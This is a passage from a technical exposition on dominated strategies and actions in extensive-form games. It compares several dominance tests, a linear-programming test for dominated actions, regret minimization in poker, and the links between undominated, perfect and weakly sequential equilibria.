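This definition keeps Pass in the task game, because a player who plans Wrong after Keep and holds that plan fixed would lose by switching from Pass to Keep when player 2 chooses Right. It also keeps Wait in the delay game. The weak version requires a strict gain for each of the player's strategies that chooses Wait, but a player who waits and then chooses Right gets 1, the same as by taking the money now.

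That last condition means that if a strategy can reach *I* and gives a weakly dominated move there positive probability, moving this probability to *p* never lowers the payoff and sometimes raises it. The strategy is therefore weakly dominated in the whole game. Ganzfried's test rules out only strategies that are also weakly dominated in the strategic form, so an algorithm can safely use it to delete moves from the tree.

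### Treating each information set as a separate player

In the agent form, each information set belongs to a separate player, called an agent, who receives the same payoffs as the original owner. Player 1 in the task game becomes two agents. One chooses between Pass and Keep, and the other chooses between Right and Wrong if the first chose Keep. A move is weakly dominated in the agent form if another move, or a lottery over the agent's moves, does at least as well against every combination of choices at the other information sets and better against some.

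For the agent who chooses between Pass and Keep, Pass gives a payoff of 1 if player 2 chooses Right, and Keep gives 1 if the second agent does. Pass is therefore better when only player 2 chooses Right, and Keep is better when only the second agent does. Neither move dominates the other, so the equilibrium in which player 1 passes the task and everyone plans to choose Right is undominated in the agent form, although player 1's strategy is weakly dominated in the strategic form.

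The delay game gives the opposite result. The first agent gets 1 from Now whatever the second agent chooses, but gets 1 from Wait only if the second agent chooses Right, so Now weakly dominates Wait. Yet "Wait, then Right" was undominated in the strategic form, so neither form's test implies the other's.

Agent-form dominance is close to Ganzfried's definition, since both change one move and cover every possibility for the player's other moves. But agent-form dominance requires a strict gain in only one case, and that case may involve a later mistake by the same player. So it removes every move that Ganzfried's weak test removes, plus some others, such as Wait.

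The agent form also removes every move that the endpoint test removes. If the worst payoff after *b* is at least the best payoff after *a*, then *b* never does worse than *a*. The strict difference between some pair of endpoints ensures that *b* does better in at least one case. Pass survives in the agent form, so neither of these more demanding tests can remove it.

### Letting the later moves change too

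Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, allows the player to change the later plan together with the current move. A move *a* at *I* is strictly dominated if the player has a strategy that does better from *I* on than every strategy that chooses *a* there, against all opponents' strategies that allow play to reach *I*. Gibson assumes that the player tries to reach *I*, and he weights each endpoint by the probability that the opponents and chance allow play to reach it.

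Pass no longer survives under the weak version of this definition, because "Keep, then Right" does at least as well as any plan that begins with Pass, and better when player 2 chooses Wrong. This argument doesn't require Keep to be a good choice for a player who would follow it with Wrong.

But the weak version also removes Wait, because the inequality need only be strict for one combination of strategies, and that combination may include the player's own choice of Wrong. Gibson states that any strategy that can reach *I* and sometimes uses a weakly dominated move there is itself weakly dominated. If the definition is read literally, the delay game is a counterexample, because Wait counts as a weakly dominated move but no strategy ever earns more than the 1 that "Wait, then Right" earns. Gibson's statement is correct for strictly dominated moves, where the later plan cannot produce a tie.

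Even with this freedom to replan, checking moves one at a time can miss bad strategies. Gibson gives a two-player game in which one complete strategy always earns 1 more than another, although no move at any information set is even weakly dominated.

### Conditional dominance

One can also keep comparing complete strategies and restrict the cases in which the comparison counts. Shimoji and Watson (1998), in *Conditional dominance, rationalizability, and game forms*, introduced conditional dominance for this purpose. Chen and Micali (2013), in *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games*, restate the definition in a form that is easy to apply. A strategy *s* is conditionally dominated if the player has an information set *I* and a mixed strategy *σ* such that

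- *s* can reach *I*, as can every pure strategy to which *σ* gives positive probability, and the opponents have strategies that allow *I*;
- *σ* gives a strictly higher expected payoff than *s* against every combination of the opponents' strategies that allows *I*.

In the game with T, M and B, L and R tie only against T, so R is weakly but not strictly dominated over the whole game. Player 2's information set rules out T, so R is strictly dominated conditional on that set.

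This relation holds in general under perfect recall. We first prove it for games without chance moves. Suppose *σ* strictly dominates *s* conditional on an information set *I* that *s* can reach.

1. Build a new strategy *σ*\* as follows. Before play begins, draw a pure strategy *r* from *σ*. Follow *s* everywhere except at *I* and at the player's information sets after *I*, and follow *r* there.
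2. Take any combination of the opponents' strategies that does not allow *I*. Play never gets to a point where *σ*\* differs from *s*, so the two have equal payoffs.
3. Take any combination that does allow *I*. Under perfect recall, every path to *I* requires the same earlier moves from the player. Both *s* and *r* can reach *I*, so both make those moves and arrive at the same decision point in *I*. From there on *σ*\* does what *σ* does, so it earns the payoff of *σ*, which is higher than that of *s*.
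4. At least one combination of the opponents' strategies allows *I*. So *σ*\* never does worse than *s* and sometimes does better, which means that *s* is weakly dominated in the whole game.

With chance moves, play may reach *I* only some of the time against a given combination. The payoffs in the definition then have to count only the plays that pass through *I*, as Gibson's do. Otherwise *σ* could beat *s* because of gains in an unrelated part of the tree, which *σ*\* would not reproduce. With this restriction, the proof holds because plays that miss *I* contribute equally to *s* and *σ*\*.

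Kuhn poker, a three-card game that Gibson uses as an example, illustrates the theorem. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot and receives one card from a Jack, Queen and King. If player 1 bets another chip, player 2 must call or fold. Calling with the Jack always loses an extra chip, and folding with the King gives up a certain win. Both moves are strictly dominated at their information sets, but a complete strategy that includes one of them is only weakly dominated, because player 1 might never bet.

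### Why the converse fails

A weakly dominated strategy need not be strictly dominated conditional on any information set. For example, in the original Go and Stay game, Go weakly dominates Stay. Both players move at the same time, so each has a single information set, which play always reaches. Conditioning on it therefore rules out none of the other player's strategies. Go and Stay still give the same payoff when the other player chooses Stay, so Stay is not strictly dominated.

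The task game shows the same thing in a tree with successive moves. At player 1's first information set, Pass ties with "Keep, then Right" if player 2 chooses Right. The second information set cannot be used to eliminate Pass, because play never reaches it after Pass. Conditional strict dominance removes Wrong for player 2, whose information set comes after Pass, but it does not remove Pass for player 1.

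All these examples depend on ties. Suppose that there are no chance moves, that the player never gets the same payoff at two different endpoints, and that a pure strategy *s*′ weakly dominates a pure strategy *s*. Take a combination of the opponents' strategies against which *s*′ does better, and let *I* be the information set where play under the two strategies first differs. Against every combination that allows *I* to be reached, the two strategies lead to different endpoints and so to different payoffs. Since *s*′ never does worse, it does strictly better each time, and *s* is conditionally dominated at *I*. Chen and Micali note a more general version for generic payoffs, which also covers dominance by mixtures.

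### Admissibility wherever the strategy can lead

A natural repair is to use weak dominance at each information set instead of strict dominance. Bicchieri and Schulte define it for pure strategies. A strategy *s* is weakly dominated at *I* by *s*′ if *s*′ gives at least as high a payoff as *s* from every decision point in *I* against every combination of the opponents' strategies, and a higher payoff in at least one case. They call a strategy sequentially properly admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it at any information set it can reach.

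They prove that, with perfect recall, these are exactly the strategies that are undominated in the strategic form. The construction from the proof above gives one direction: if *s*′ weakly dominates *s* at a set that *s* can reach, then following *s* elsewhere and *s*′ from that set on weakly dominates *s* in the whole game. Conversely, if *s*′ weakly dominates *s* in the whole game, there is an information set where the two first differ on the way to different payoffs. Both can reach that set, and *s*′ weakly dominates *s* there.

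This definition removes Pass, which "Keep, then Right" dominates at the first information set, and keeps "Wait, then Right". It also keeps the plan to take 1 now and choose Wrong if one had waited. Wrong is a poor choice, but a player who takes the money never reaches the information set where it would matter. Bicchieri and Schulte also consider a stricter version that applies even to plans at information sets the strategy itself rules out. This version removes the strategy but allows exactly the same courses of play.

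Perfect recall is necessary here. In the counterexample, a player chooses L or R. L ends the game with a payoff of 1, while R leads to a second decision point that the player cannot tell from the first. There L gives 0 and R gives 1. Always choosing L and always choosing R both give 1 from the first point, but R is better from the second, so L is weakly dominated at the information set. But a player who chooses L never reaches the second point and gets the highest possible payoff.

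The equivalence also assumes that the players know which moves exist. In *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) studies games in which some players are unaware of some available moves. An information set then determines which game the player believes is being played, as well as what has happened so far. A cautious player can consider only the opposing strategies they are aware of, so even admissibility has to be defined in terms of information sets.

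### Which test to use

The tests disagree about Pass and Wait because they make different assumptions about how far players can trust their own later moves. Weak dominance in the strategic form assumes that players will carry out their plans. A player who can count on choosing Right later has no reason to rely on player 2 and nothing to fear from waiting. The agent form treats the player's own later move as no more certain than anyone else's, so its test allows Pass and rules out Wait.

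Blume and Meier find both Pass and Wait unreasonable. They say that a player 1 who passes the task is surer of player 2's choice than of their own. They also ask why anyone who could make a mistake later would risk it for no gain, though they acknowledge that van Damme did not find waiting odd. Their solution, perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, treats a player's own future mistakes as possible but far less likely than other players' mistakes, and it avoids weakly dominated choices in both forms.

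The case against Pass is stronger than the case against Wait. Switching from Pass to "Keep, then Right" guards against an error by somebody else and costs player 1 nothing. Switching from Wait to Now gains something only if the player would depart from their own plan. That may well happen in practice, but it is an additional assumption, and the argument for admissibility between complete strategies does not need it. (Work on voting in several rounds uses yet another test, which judges each vote with everyone's later play held fixed.)

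The table shows which choices each test removes. "Wait" means waiting and planning to choose Right, and "Stay" means the version of the Go and Stay game with payoffs of 10.

| Test | Pass | Wait | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint test, weak version | keeps | removes | keeps |
| Li's comparison, with a strict gain somewhere | removes | keeps | keeps |
| Ganzfried's test, weak version | keeps | keeps | removes |
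| Weak dominance in the agent form | keeps | removes | removes |
| Gibson's test, weak version | removes | removes | removes |
| Conditional strict dominance | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Admissibility at every set the strategy can reach | removes | keeps | removes |
| Weak dominance in the strategic form | removes | keeps | removes |

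## Removing dominated actions from a game

If a player will never make a dominated move, we can delete the move from the tree and look for equilibria in the remaining game. In the game with T, M and B, the move R is strictly dominated at player 2's information set. Deleting R leaves player 2 with only L. Player 1's best reply is M, so the only equilibrium is (M, L). The segment of equilibria disappears because player 2 plans R with probability at least 3/5 in each of them.

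Deleting a strictly dominated action can change the set of Nash equilibria, because an equilibrium can include such an action at an information set that play never reaches. Deleting a complete strategy that is strictly dominated over the whole game never changes the set, because no equilibrium uses such a strategy.

### What deletion preserves

Suppose a lottery *p* over the other moves at an information set *I* dominates the move *a*, strictly or weakly, by Ganzfried's definition. Delete *a* and everything that can only follow it. Every equilibrium of the reduced game then extends to an equilibrium of the original game:

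1. Take an equilibrium of the reduced game. Give *a* probability zero, and choose any moves at the information sets that play can reach only after *a*.
2. The other players cannot gain by deviating. Since *a* never occurs, each of their deviations has the same payoff as in the reduced game.
3. Suppose the owner of *a* could gain by deviating. If the deviation uses *a*, shift that probability to *p*. Dominance ensures that the payoff does not fall, so the new deviation is also profitable. But it does not use *a*, so it was already available in the reduced game, which contradicts step 1.

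Deletion therefore never creates an equilibrium. It also never eliminates all of them, because the reduced game is finite and has at least one. Both facts still hold after several deletions, although the order of deletion can affect which equilibria survive if some of the dominance is weak. (The moves chosen in step 1 may be foolish, so the extended equilibrium need not be subgame perfect.)

If *a* is strictly dominated, no equilibrium that reaches *I* with positive probability uses *a* there, because the player who moves at *I* would gain by switching to *p*. But an equilibrium can use a weakly dominated action at an information set it reaches. In the Go and Stay game with payoffs of 10, (Stay, Stay) is an equilibrium that reaches both information sets, and deleting Stay removes it.

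Weakly dominated strategies can also appear in equilibria of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Mistakes in Games* (Ganzfried, 2019) adds a fourth option, Q, to rock-paper-scissors. Q gives player 1 the same payoffs as rock, except against player 2's Q, where rock ties and Q loses. Rock weakly dominates Q, but player 1 can still mix paper, scissors and Q equally in equilibrium if player 2 mixes rock, paper and scissors equally. Deleting Q removes this equilibrium but doesn't change either player's expected equilibrium payoff, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoffs.

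A single deletion also preserves the outcome of every undominated equilibrium, so the only equilibria whose outcomes disappear are those in which some player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Any strategy that can reach *I* and uses *a* there is weakly dominated in the whole game. A player in an undominated equilibrium can therefore plan *a* at *I* only if their own strategy prevents *I* from being reached. Changing that plan affects nobody's payoff, whatever the other players do.

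### Why deleting whole strategies is not enough

Consider a game in which chance shows player 1 a red or a black card with equal probability. Player 1 then bets or passes, and player 2 chooses X or Y without seeing anything. Passing pays player 1 nothing. A bet on red pays 1 against X and −2 against Y, and a bet on black pays −2 against X and 1 against Y. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

| | X | Y |
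|---|---|---|
| Always bet | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Bet only on red | 1/2 | −1 |
| Bet only on black | −1 | 1/2 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

"Never bet" strictly dominates "Always bet", so we can cross out the first row of the table. But the tree stays the same, because neither bet is a dominated action. Betting on red is part of "Bet only on red", which is the best reply to X, and betting on black is part of "Bet only on black", which is the best reply to Y.

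The table can also be far too large to write down. In a simplified poker game that Ganzfried uses as a test case, each player chooses between two moves with each of 169 kinds of starting hand. Each player therefore has 338 moves but 2^169 pure strategies, or about 7 × 10^50. A practical method has to test the moves without listing the strategies.

### A polynomial-time test

Ganzfried gives a method for testing whether an action is dominated in two-player games with perfect recall. Suppose we want to test player 1's action *c* at a reachable information set *I*, and player 1 has no further decisions after *I*.

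The method describes player 2's behaviour by a realization plan, *y*. For each sequence of moves that player 2 could make, *y* gives the product of the probabilities that player 2 assigns to those moves. The empty sequence has value 1. At each information set, the value of the sequence that led there equals the sum of the values of the sequences formed by adding one of the moves available there. For example, if player 2 makes a first move with probability 1/2 and then chooses between two moves with equal probability, the two longer sequences have value 1/4 each. These conditions are linear, and *y* has only one value per move, plus one for the empty sequence.

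Now suppose player 1 makes the moves that lead to *I*. Two quantities are linear in *y*:

- The probability of reaching *I* is *d*·*y*, where *d* is the reach vector. To construct it, start with zeros. For each decision point in *I*, multiply the chance probabilities on the path there, and add the result to the entry for player 2's sequence on that path.
- The expected gain from replacing *c* with a lottery *p* over the other moves is *b*(*p*)·*y*. The entries of *b*(*p*) are differences between payoffs at endpoints, weighted by the probabilities of chance moves and of the moves in *p*.

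The move *c* is strictly dominated exactly when some *p* and some *ε* > 0 satisfy *b*(*p*)·*y* ≥ *ε*(*d*·*y*) for every plan *y*. The factor *d*·*y* scales the required gain by the probability of reaching *I*, because the choice of move at *I* affects payoffs only if play gets there. A single *ε* works for every *y* because player 2 has finitely many pure plans. If *p* yields a gain against each pure plan that reaches *I*, the smallest ratio of gain to reach probability is positive and can serve as *ε*.

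There may still be exponentially many pure plans, but linear programming duality avoids checking each one by working backwards through player 2's information sets. Let *v* = *b*(*p*) − *εd*, and give each of player 2's information sets a number *λ*. For every move there, *λ* may be at most the entry of *v* for the sequence ending in that move, plus the *λ*s of the information sets player 2 can reach next. Each *λ* is then a lower bound on the total from that point on, whatever player 2 does. The inequality holds for every plan exactly when we can choose the *λ*s so that the corresponding number for the start of the game is at least zero. A single linear program can therefore choose *p*, *ε* and the *λ*s together to maximize *ε*. If the maximum is above zero, *c* is strictly dominated.

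To test R in the game with T, M and B, we swap the players' roles. Replacing R with L gains player 2 nothing after T, 1 after M and 1 after B. The reach vector has entries 0, 1 and 1, so the entries of *v* are 0, 1 − *ε* and 1 − *ε*. None of them may be negative, so the largest possible *ε* is 1 and R is strictly dominated. If player 2 instead received 2 after B and R, the last entry would be −1 − *ε*, the largest possible *ε* would be −1, and R would survive.

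Testing for weak dominance requires a second program, which sets *ε* to zero, so that the gain can never be negative, and maximises the gain against a player 2 who chooses uniformly at random at every information set. This random plan gives every pure strategy of player 2 positive probability, so the gain against it is positive exactly when *p* gains against at least one of those strategies. In the Go and Stay game with payoffs of 10, switching from Stay to Go gains 1 against Go and nothing against Stay. The first program therefore has a maximum of 0 and the second a maximum of 1/2, so Stay is weakly but not strictly dominated.

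Each move requires at most two programs of polynomial size. Every round of deletion before the last removes at least one move, so repeated deletion also takes polynomial time.

The software package Gambit can also delete dominated actions. According to its manual page *Investigating dominated strategies and actions*, a strictly dominated action is worse than another one whatever the player believes at the information set. Ganzfried found that Gambit did not delete the sure loss of 50 in the coin example, where the gamble pays −100 or 100. The manual's wording would explain this, since a player who was certain that the coin had landed badly would prefer to lose 50. But the linear program takes into account that the tree fixes the probability of each outcome at 1/2.

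### Why the test stops at two players and last decisions

An earlier version of Ganzfried's paper stated the result for any number of players. The current version limits it to two-player games and to information sets after which the player who moves there has no further decisions.

With two opponents, the gain depends on products of their probabilities, so it is no longer linear. In the strategic form, Conitzer and Sandholm can treat all the opponents as one player, because the table lists every combination of their strategies. In a tree, the merged player might know something at one opponent's information set and no longer know it at a later one, where the other opponent moves. The merged player would then lack perfect recall, and realization plans would no longer describe its possible behaviour correctly.

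A later decision by the same player causes a similar problem. Ganzfried's definition requires *p* to do well whatever the player does later, so the test has to treat the player's later choices like an opponent's. The complexity of the test in both cases is an open question.

In two-player Kuhn poker, a first bet with the Queen falls outside these limits. Player 1 can instead check, and must then call or fold if player 2 bets. Once we delete calling with the Jack and folding with the King, Gibson's definition also rules out the first bet with the Queen. That bet wins 1 chip from a Jack and loses 2 to a King, for an average loss of 1/2 chip. Checking, and then calling any bet with probability 2/3, loses at most 1/3 of a chip on average.

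Ganzfried's definition keeps this bet because it holds the later move fixed. If player 2 always bets, a player who checks and then folds loses 1 chip each time, which is worse than −1/2. The proof about extending equilibria still works with Gibson's definition if step 3 also replaces the later plan.

### Results in all-in poker

Ganzfried tried the test on a two-player version of no-limit Texas Hold'em. Player 1 puts in a forced bet of 100 chips, the small blind, and player 2 puts in 200, the big blind. Player 1 must then bet everything or fold, and if player 1 bets, player 2 must call or fold. Each player acts at most once, so the test applies to every decision.

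Only the ranks of the two cards and whether they share a suit matter, so there are 169 kinds of starting hand. The table shows how many of these had neither move dominated after elimination finished.

| Stack, in big blinds | Rounds of deletion | Undecided hands, player 1 | Undecided hands, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 84 | 73 |
| 5 | 4 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

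With stacks of 8 big blinds, Ganzfried deleted a strictly dominated action for 85 of player 1's hands and then for 96 of player 2's. Neither weak dominance nor another round of deletion removed anything further. The endpoint test removed nothing in this game.

The later rounds matter more when stacks are small. At 5 big blinds, the first round removes folding for many of player 1's hands. It cannot remove betting for any hand, because even the worst hand wins the blinds if player 2 always folds. Once player 2 has to call with strong hands, betting with a seven and a two of different suits becomes dominated, so the second round removes it.

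These numbers show that dominance can settle most decisions in a game that people actually play. However, a linear program can solve the full two-player game directly, so deletion was not needed. Ganzfried expects deletion to help more in games with more players, which are much harder to solve.

### Three players

In three-player Kuhn poker, the deck has four cards, Jack to Ace, and each player may bet one chip. In *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) wrote the equilibrium conditions as quadratic constraints and gave them to a commercial solver. After he removed dominated actions, the solver found an equilibrium in 2.47 seconds, but it could not find one for the full game in 24 hours.

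The two-player test does not apply to this game, so the deleted actions came from an earlier analysis of it. They are calling with the Jack, folding the Ace to a bet, calling with the Queen after a bet and a call, and checking the Ace after two checks. All four are easy to verify by hand. For example, a Queen loses when both opponents are still in the hand, because only one of them can have the Jack. Deleting these actions cut the tree from 601 nodes to 415.

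A later result makes the contrast between 2.47 seconds and 24 hours a weaker case for deletion than it first appears. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) added finite limits to auxiliary variables that previously had none. One group of these variables measures how much a player loses by being forced to make a particular sequence of moves. This loss cannot exceed the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs.

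With limits on one or both groups of auxiliary variables, the solver found an equilibrium of the full game in all eight set-ups, in 0.6 to 16.3 seconds. Without any limits, it found none in 300 seconds. The original difficulty therefore came largely from the way the problem was written. Deleting dominated actions still shrinks a game with little computation, but the solver didn't need it here. The timings are erratic, since tighter limits sometimes made the solver slower, and each comes from a single run.

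### Learning to avoid dominated actions

Some algorithms learn to avoid dominated actions without anyone deleting them. Counterfactual regret minimization, which is widely used in computer poker, simulates repeated play. At each information set, it tracks each move's regret, which is a running total of how much better that move would have done than the strategy in use. Each amount added to the total is weighted by the probability that the opponents and chance allow play to reach that information set. In the next round, the algorithm plays the moves with positive regret in proportion to their regret.

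In the game with T, M and B, suppose both players start by choosing each action with equal probability. Player 2's information set has weight 2/3. L earns 1 there, R earns 0 and the current mixture earns 1/2, so L's regret is 1/3 and R's is −1/3. For player 1, M earns 2.5 while T and B earn 2, so only M has positive regret. In the second round the players choose M and L, and they stay at that equilibrium.

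But if the algorithm started with player 1 choosing T and player 2 planning R, player 2's information set would have weight zero. Neither L nor R would accumulate any regret, and the players could stay with those strategies indefinitely.

Gibson proved that a strictly dominated action's regret becomes negative after finitely many rounds and stays negative if, in at least a fixed share of rounds, the opponents allow play to reach the action's information set with probability above some fixed level. This rules out the second starting point above. The result also covers actions that become strictly dominated after others are deleted, if they meet the same condition.

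The algorithm does not play a dominated action with negative regret if another action at the same information set has positive regret. If no action there has positive regret, the algorithm's choice is arbitrary. Gibson therefore also assumes that the share of rounds in which this happens anywhere in the game tree tends to zero. The share of rounds that use the dominated action then tends to zero too. Gibson could not prove that this assumption always holds, but in experiments such rounds became rarer.

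A similar result holds for strictly dominated complete strategies, but it covers only the strategies used in each round, not their average. In one of Gibson's examples, two players alternate between (A, a) and (B, b) without any positive regret. Player 1's average strategy mixes A and B equally, and a third move, C, strictly dominates that mixture.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, so programs usually keep it. For games with more players, Gibson suggests using the current strategy instead, which halves the memory required. In three-player Texas Hold'em, this version took a quarter of the time to match Gibson's agent that won the three-player events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Gibson leaves open how much avoiding dominance contributes to such success in large games.

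### Undominated mistakes

Many poor moves are not dominated. Ganzfried defines a mistake as a strategy or action that has probability zero in every Nash equilibrium. The table gives player 1's payoffs in a small zero-sum game that illustrates the difference.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | −1 |
| G | 2 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 3 |

F is the best reply to X, so it is undominated. In the only equilibrium, player 2 plays X and Y with probability 1/2 each, and player 1 plays G with probability 3/4 and H with probability 1/4. Against player 2's mix, G and H are each worth 1.5 to player 1 and F is worth 1, so playing F is a mistake.

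Ganzfried generated zero-sum games with random payoffs and counted player 1's dominated strategies and mistakes:

| Strategies per player | Average number strictly dominated | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 4.73 |
| 50 | 0 | 24.85 |

In random games where each player has 50 strategies, about half the strategies are mistakes and none are dominated. Weak dominance removes no more strategies than strict dominance, because random payoffs almost never tie. Real games have more structure, so they may have more dominated strategies, as all-in poker does.

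Dominance is very useful in Kuhn poker with three cards, but it becomes less useful as the deck grows. In a small three-card tournament that Ganzfried describes, players who avoided dominated actions and otherwise chose at random came out ahead overall, although they lost to equilibrium strategies. With 100 cards, 93 of each player's 400 actions are mistakes, but only two of player 1's and three of player 2's are dominated.

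Those counts use the endpoint test, but expected payoffs would not help player 2 much when facing a bet. If player 1 bets only with the lowest card, calling with any other card wins, but if player 1 bets only with the highest card, every call loses. So calling is dominated only with the lowest card and folding only with the highest. But in all-in poker, player 1 acts first, so chance alone determines which hands player 1 may face. That makes it possible to rule out many of player 1's folds immediately, which limits the hands player 2 has to consider.

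Mistakes are less useful than dominated actions for simplifying a game. Ganzfried's method for finding them in two-player zero-sum games starts by computing an equilibrium, which deletion was supposed to make easier. Deleting a mistake also keeps all the old equilibria but can create new ones, the opposite of what deleting a dominated action does. Suppose player 1 chooses between a sure 1 and a bet that pays 2 if player 2 chooses X and 0 otherwise, and player 2 pays whatever player 1 wins. Player 1 takes the sure 1 in every equilibrium, but player 2 must choose X at most half the time, or the bet would be better. If we delete the bet, player 2 can choose X with any probability.

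## What undominated play guarantees about beliefs

By the full-support theorem, an undominated strategy is a best reply to some belief that gives every combination of the opponents' strategies positive probability, even though the definition of weak dominance doesn't mention beliefs. With such a belief, the player can apply Bayes' rule at every information set that their own strategy doesn't rule out, including those that nobody expects play to reach.

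### One belief for the whole plan

Let *s* be an undominated strategy and *μ* a full-support belief to which it is a best reply. At every information set *I* that *s* does not exclude, the rest of *s* is optimal under the belief that Bayes' rule derives from *μ*:

1. Some combination of the opponents' strategies allows play to reach *I* when the player uses *s*. Since *μ* gives that combination positive probability, play reaches *I* with some probability *q* above zero. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities for the decision points in *I* and for the opponents' later moves.
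2. Suppose that, under these probabilities, another plan from *I* on would earn *g* more than *s* on average.
3. Let the player follow *s* up to *I* and the other plan from there. Under perfect recall, this changes nothing in plays that miss *I*.
4. The new strategy earns *qg* more than *s* against *μ*. That is impossible, because *s* is a best reply to *μ*.

The converse also holds. Suppose that a single full-support belief makes *s* optimal at every information set that *s* does not exclude. These include every set where the player might move for the first time. The player cannot affect the probability of reaching any of those sets, and *s* is optimal from each of them onward, so *s* is a best reply to the belief as a whole. Because the belief has full support, *s* is therefore undominated.

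The same belief has to justify all of a player's moves. In the earlier game, player 1 sees a red or a black card and then bets or passes. If player 2 chooses X with probability *x*, betting on red is worth 3*x* − 2 to player 1 and betting on black is worth 1 − 3*x*. Passing is worth 0, so betting on red is optimal if *x* is at least 2/3, and betting on black is optimal if *x* is at most 1/3. Player 1 learns nothing about player 2's choice from the card, so *x* must be the same for both cards. No single belief therefore justifies "Always bet", which is why it is dominated.

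The guarantee does not cover excluded information sets, and *μ* need not resemble what the opponents will actually do. Nash equilibrium helps with the second problem.

### What equilibrium adds with two players

Suppose that *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ form an undominated equilibrium of a finite two-player game. Player 1's strategy *σ*₁ is a best reply to *σ*₂, because this is an equilibrium, and to some full-support belief *μ*₂ about player 2, because *σ*₁ is undominated. With only one opponent, *μ*₂ is itself a mixed strategy of player 2, so we can average the two:

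(1 − *ε*)*σ*₂ + *εμ*₂

Any strategy's payoff against this average is the same average of its payoffs against *σ*₂ and *μ*₂. No strategy does better than *σ*₁ against either, so *σ*₁ is a best reply to the average for every *ε* between 0 and 1. For any positive *ε*, the average has full support, and it approaches *σ*₂ as *ε* goes to zero. The same argument works for player 2.

This makes the equilibrium perfect in the strategic form. *Refinements of Nash equilibrium* (van Damme 1991) reports Selten's result that an equilibrium is perfect exactly when its strategies are best replies to each combination in some sequence of full-support strategy combinations that converges to it. The existence proof for undominated equilibria showed that every perfect equilibrium is undominated, so with two players the perfect equilibria and the undominated equilibria are the same.

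If equilibrium play reaches an information set, the belief there computed from the average approaches the correct one as *ε* shrinks. But if player 2's equilibrium strategy prevents play from reaching the set, only the *μ*₂ part of the average can lead there. The factor *ε* then cancels in Bayes' rule, so the belief depends entirely on *μ*₂.

The variant of the T, M and B game in which player 2 gets 2 after B and R is an example, with the roles reversed. Player 1 plays T in equilibrium. Suppose player 2's full-support belief gives T probability 1/2, M probability 1/8 and B probability 3/8. After averaging, M has probability *ε*/8 and B has 3*ε*/8. So if player 2 gets to move, B has probability 3/4 whatever the size of *ε*. Player 2 then expects 1.5 from R and 1 from L, and so plans R.

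All of this requires a finite game. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) includes a game with infinitely many actions where the only Nash equilibrium has both players using weakly dominated strategies.

### Reny's weakly sequential equilibrium

Philip Reny arrived at a similar condition by weakening sequential equilibrium. Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, starts from the objection, mentioned earlier, that a player who has already deviated may not be rational. In the precise version given by Man (2009), in *Forward Induction Equilibrium*, a weakly sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs such that

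- the beliefs are consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense;
- at every information set that a player's own strategy does not exclude, the strategy is optimal from there on, given the beliefs and the other players' strategies.

Sequential equilibrium requires optimality at the excluded sets too. The two concepts can therefore differ only if some player moves at least twice along a path. (The name is a trap. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* uses "weak sequential equilibrium" for a concept that applies Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches.)

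Reny interprets a strategy as the player's own plan at the information sets it can lead to. At information sets the strategy rules out, Reny interprets it as the other players' prediction of what this player would do after departing from the plan. The predicted move therefore doesn't have to be a good one for that player.

Every strategic-form perfect equilibrium corresponds to a weakly sequential one. So with two players, every undominated equilibrium has a weakly sequential counterpart with the same outcome. The reverse is false, since every Nash equilibrium of a game with simultaneous moves is weakly sequential, including (Stay, Stay) in the Go and Stay game.

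To exclude dominated strategies, Man requires strategies to be optimal at the same information sets, but against opponents who make mistakes with small probabilities that shrink to zero. Reny had proved that this stronger condition is equivalent to strategic-form perfection. So in a two-player game, an undominated equilibrium is one in which each player's strategy is optimal at every information set it doesn't rule out, against an opponent who is almost certain to play the equilibrium strategy. Quasi-perfect equilibrium extends the condition to the information sets a player's own strategy rules out.

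Reny also used perfect equilibrium to prove that weakly sequential equilibria exist. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium*, point out that perfection is sufficient but not necessary for this. They give a direct proof and numerical methods for finding such equilibria.

### Undominated but not subgame perfect

Undominated play puts no restriction on excluded information sets, and Hillas and Kohlberg use the following game to argue that dominance misses some unreasonable equilibria. Player 1 first chooses T, which ends the game, or B. After B, player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L, C or R without seeing that second choice.

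| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| B, then U | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| B, then D | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

If player 2 tosses a fair coin between L and C, player 1's expected payoff is 4 from B followed by U and 3.5 from B followed by D. T is therefore a best reply, and T with the coin toss is a Nash equilibrium. But the part of the game after B is a subgame, and its equilibria give player 1 a payoff of 8, 7 or 6. Player 1 should choose B when expecting any of these equilibria, so the outcome (5, 4) is not subgame perfect.

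Hillas and Kohlberg say that no strategy here dominates another. This is true of the pure strategies in the table, but R weakly dominates the coin toss. The coin toss gives player 2 a payoff of 2.5 after U and 3 after D, while R gives 3 in both cases.

No undominated strategy of player 2 supports T. Let *p* be the probability of U after B. L is worth 5*p* to player 2 and C is worth 6(1 − *p*), so they tie only at *p* = 6/11, where both are worth about 2.73, less than the 3 from R. An undominated strategy therefore never mixes L with C. If player 2 uses only L and R, U is worth at least 6 to player 1, and if player 2 uses only C and R, D is worth at least 6. In both cases, player 1 prefers B to T.

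The example does work as a counterexample to a weaker test, which only forbids playing dominated pure strategies with positive probability. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* calls such tests "fairly permissive" and gives another equilibrium that passes such a test even though both players' mixed strategies are weakly dominated.

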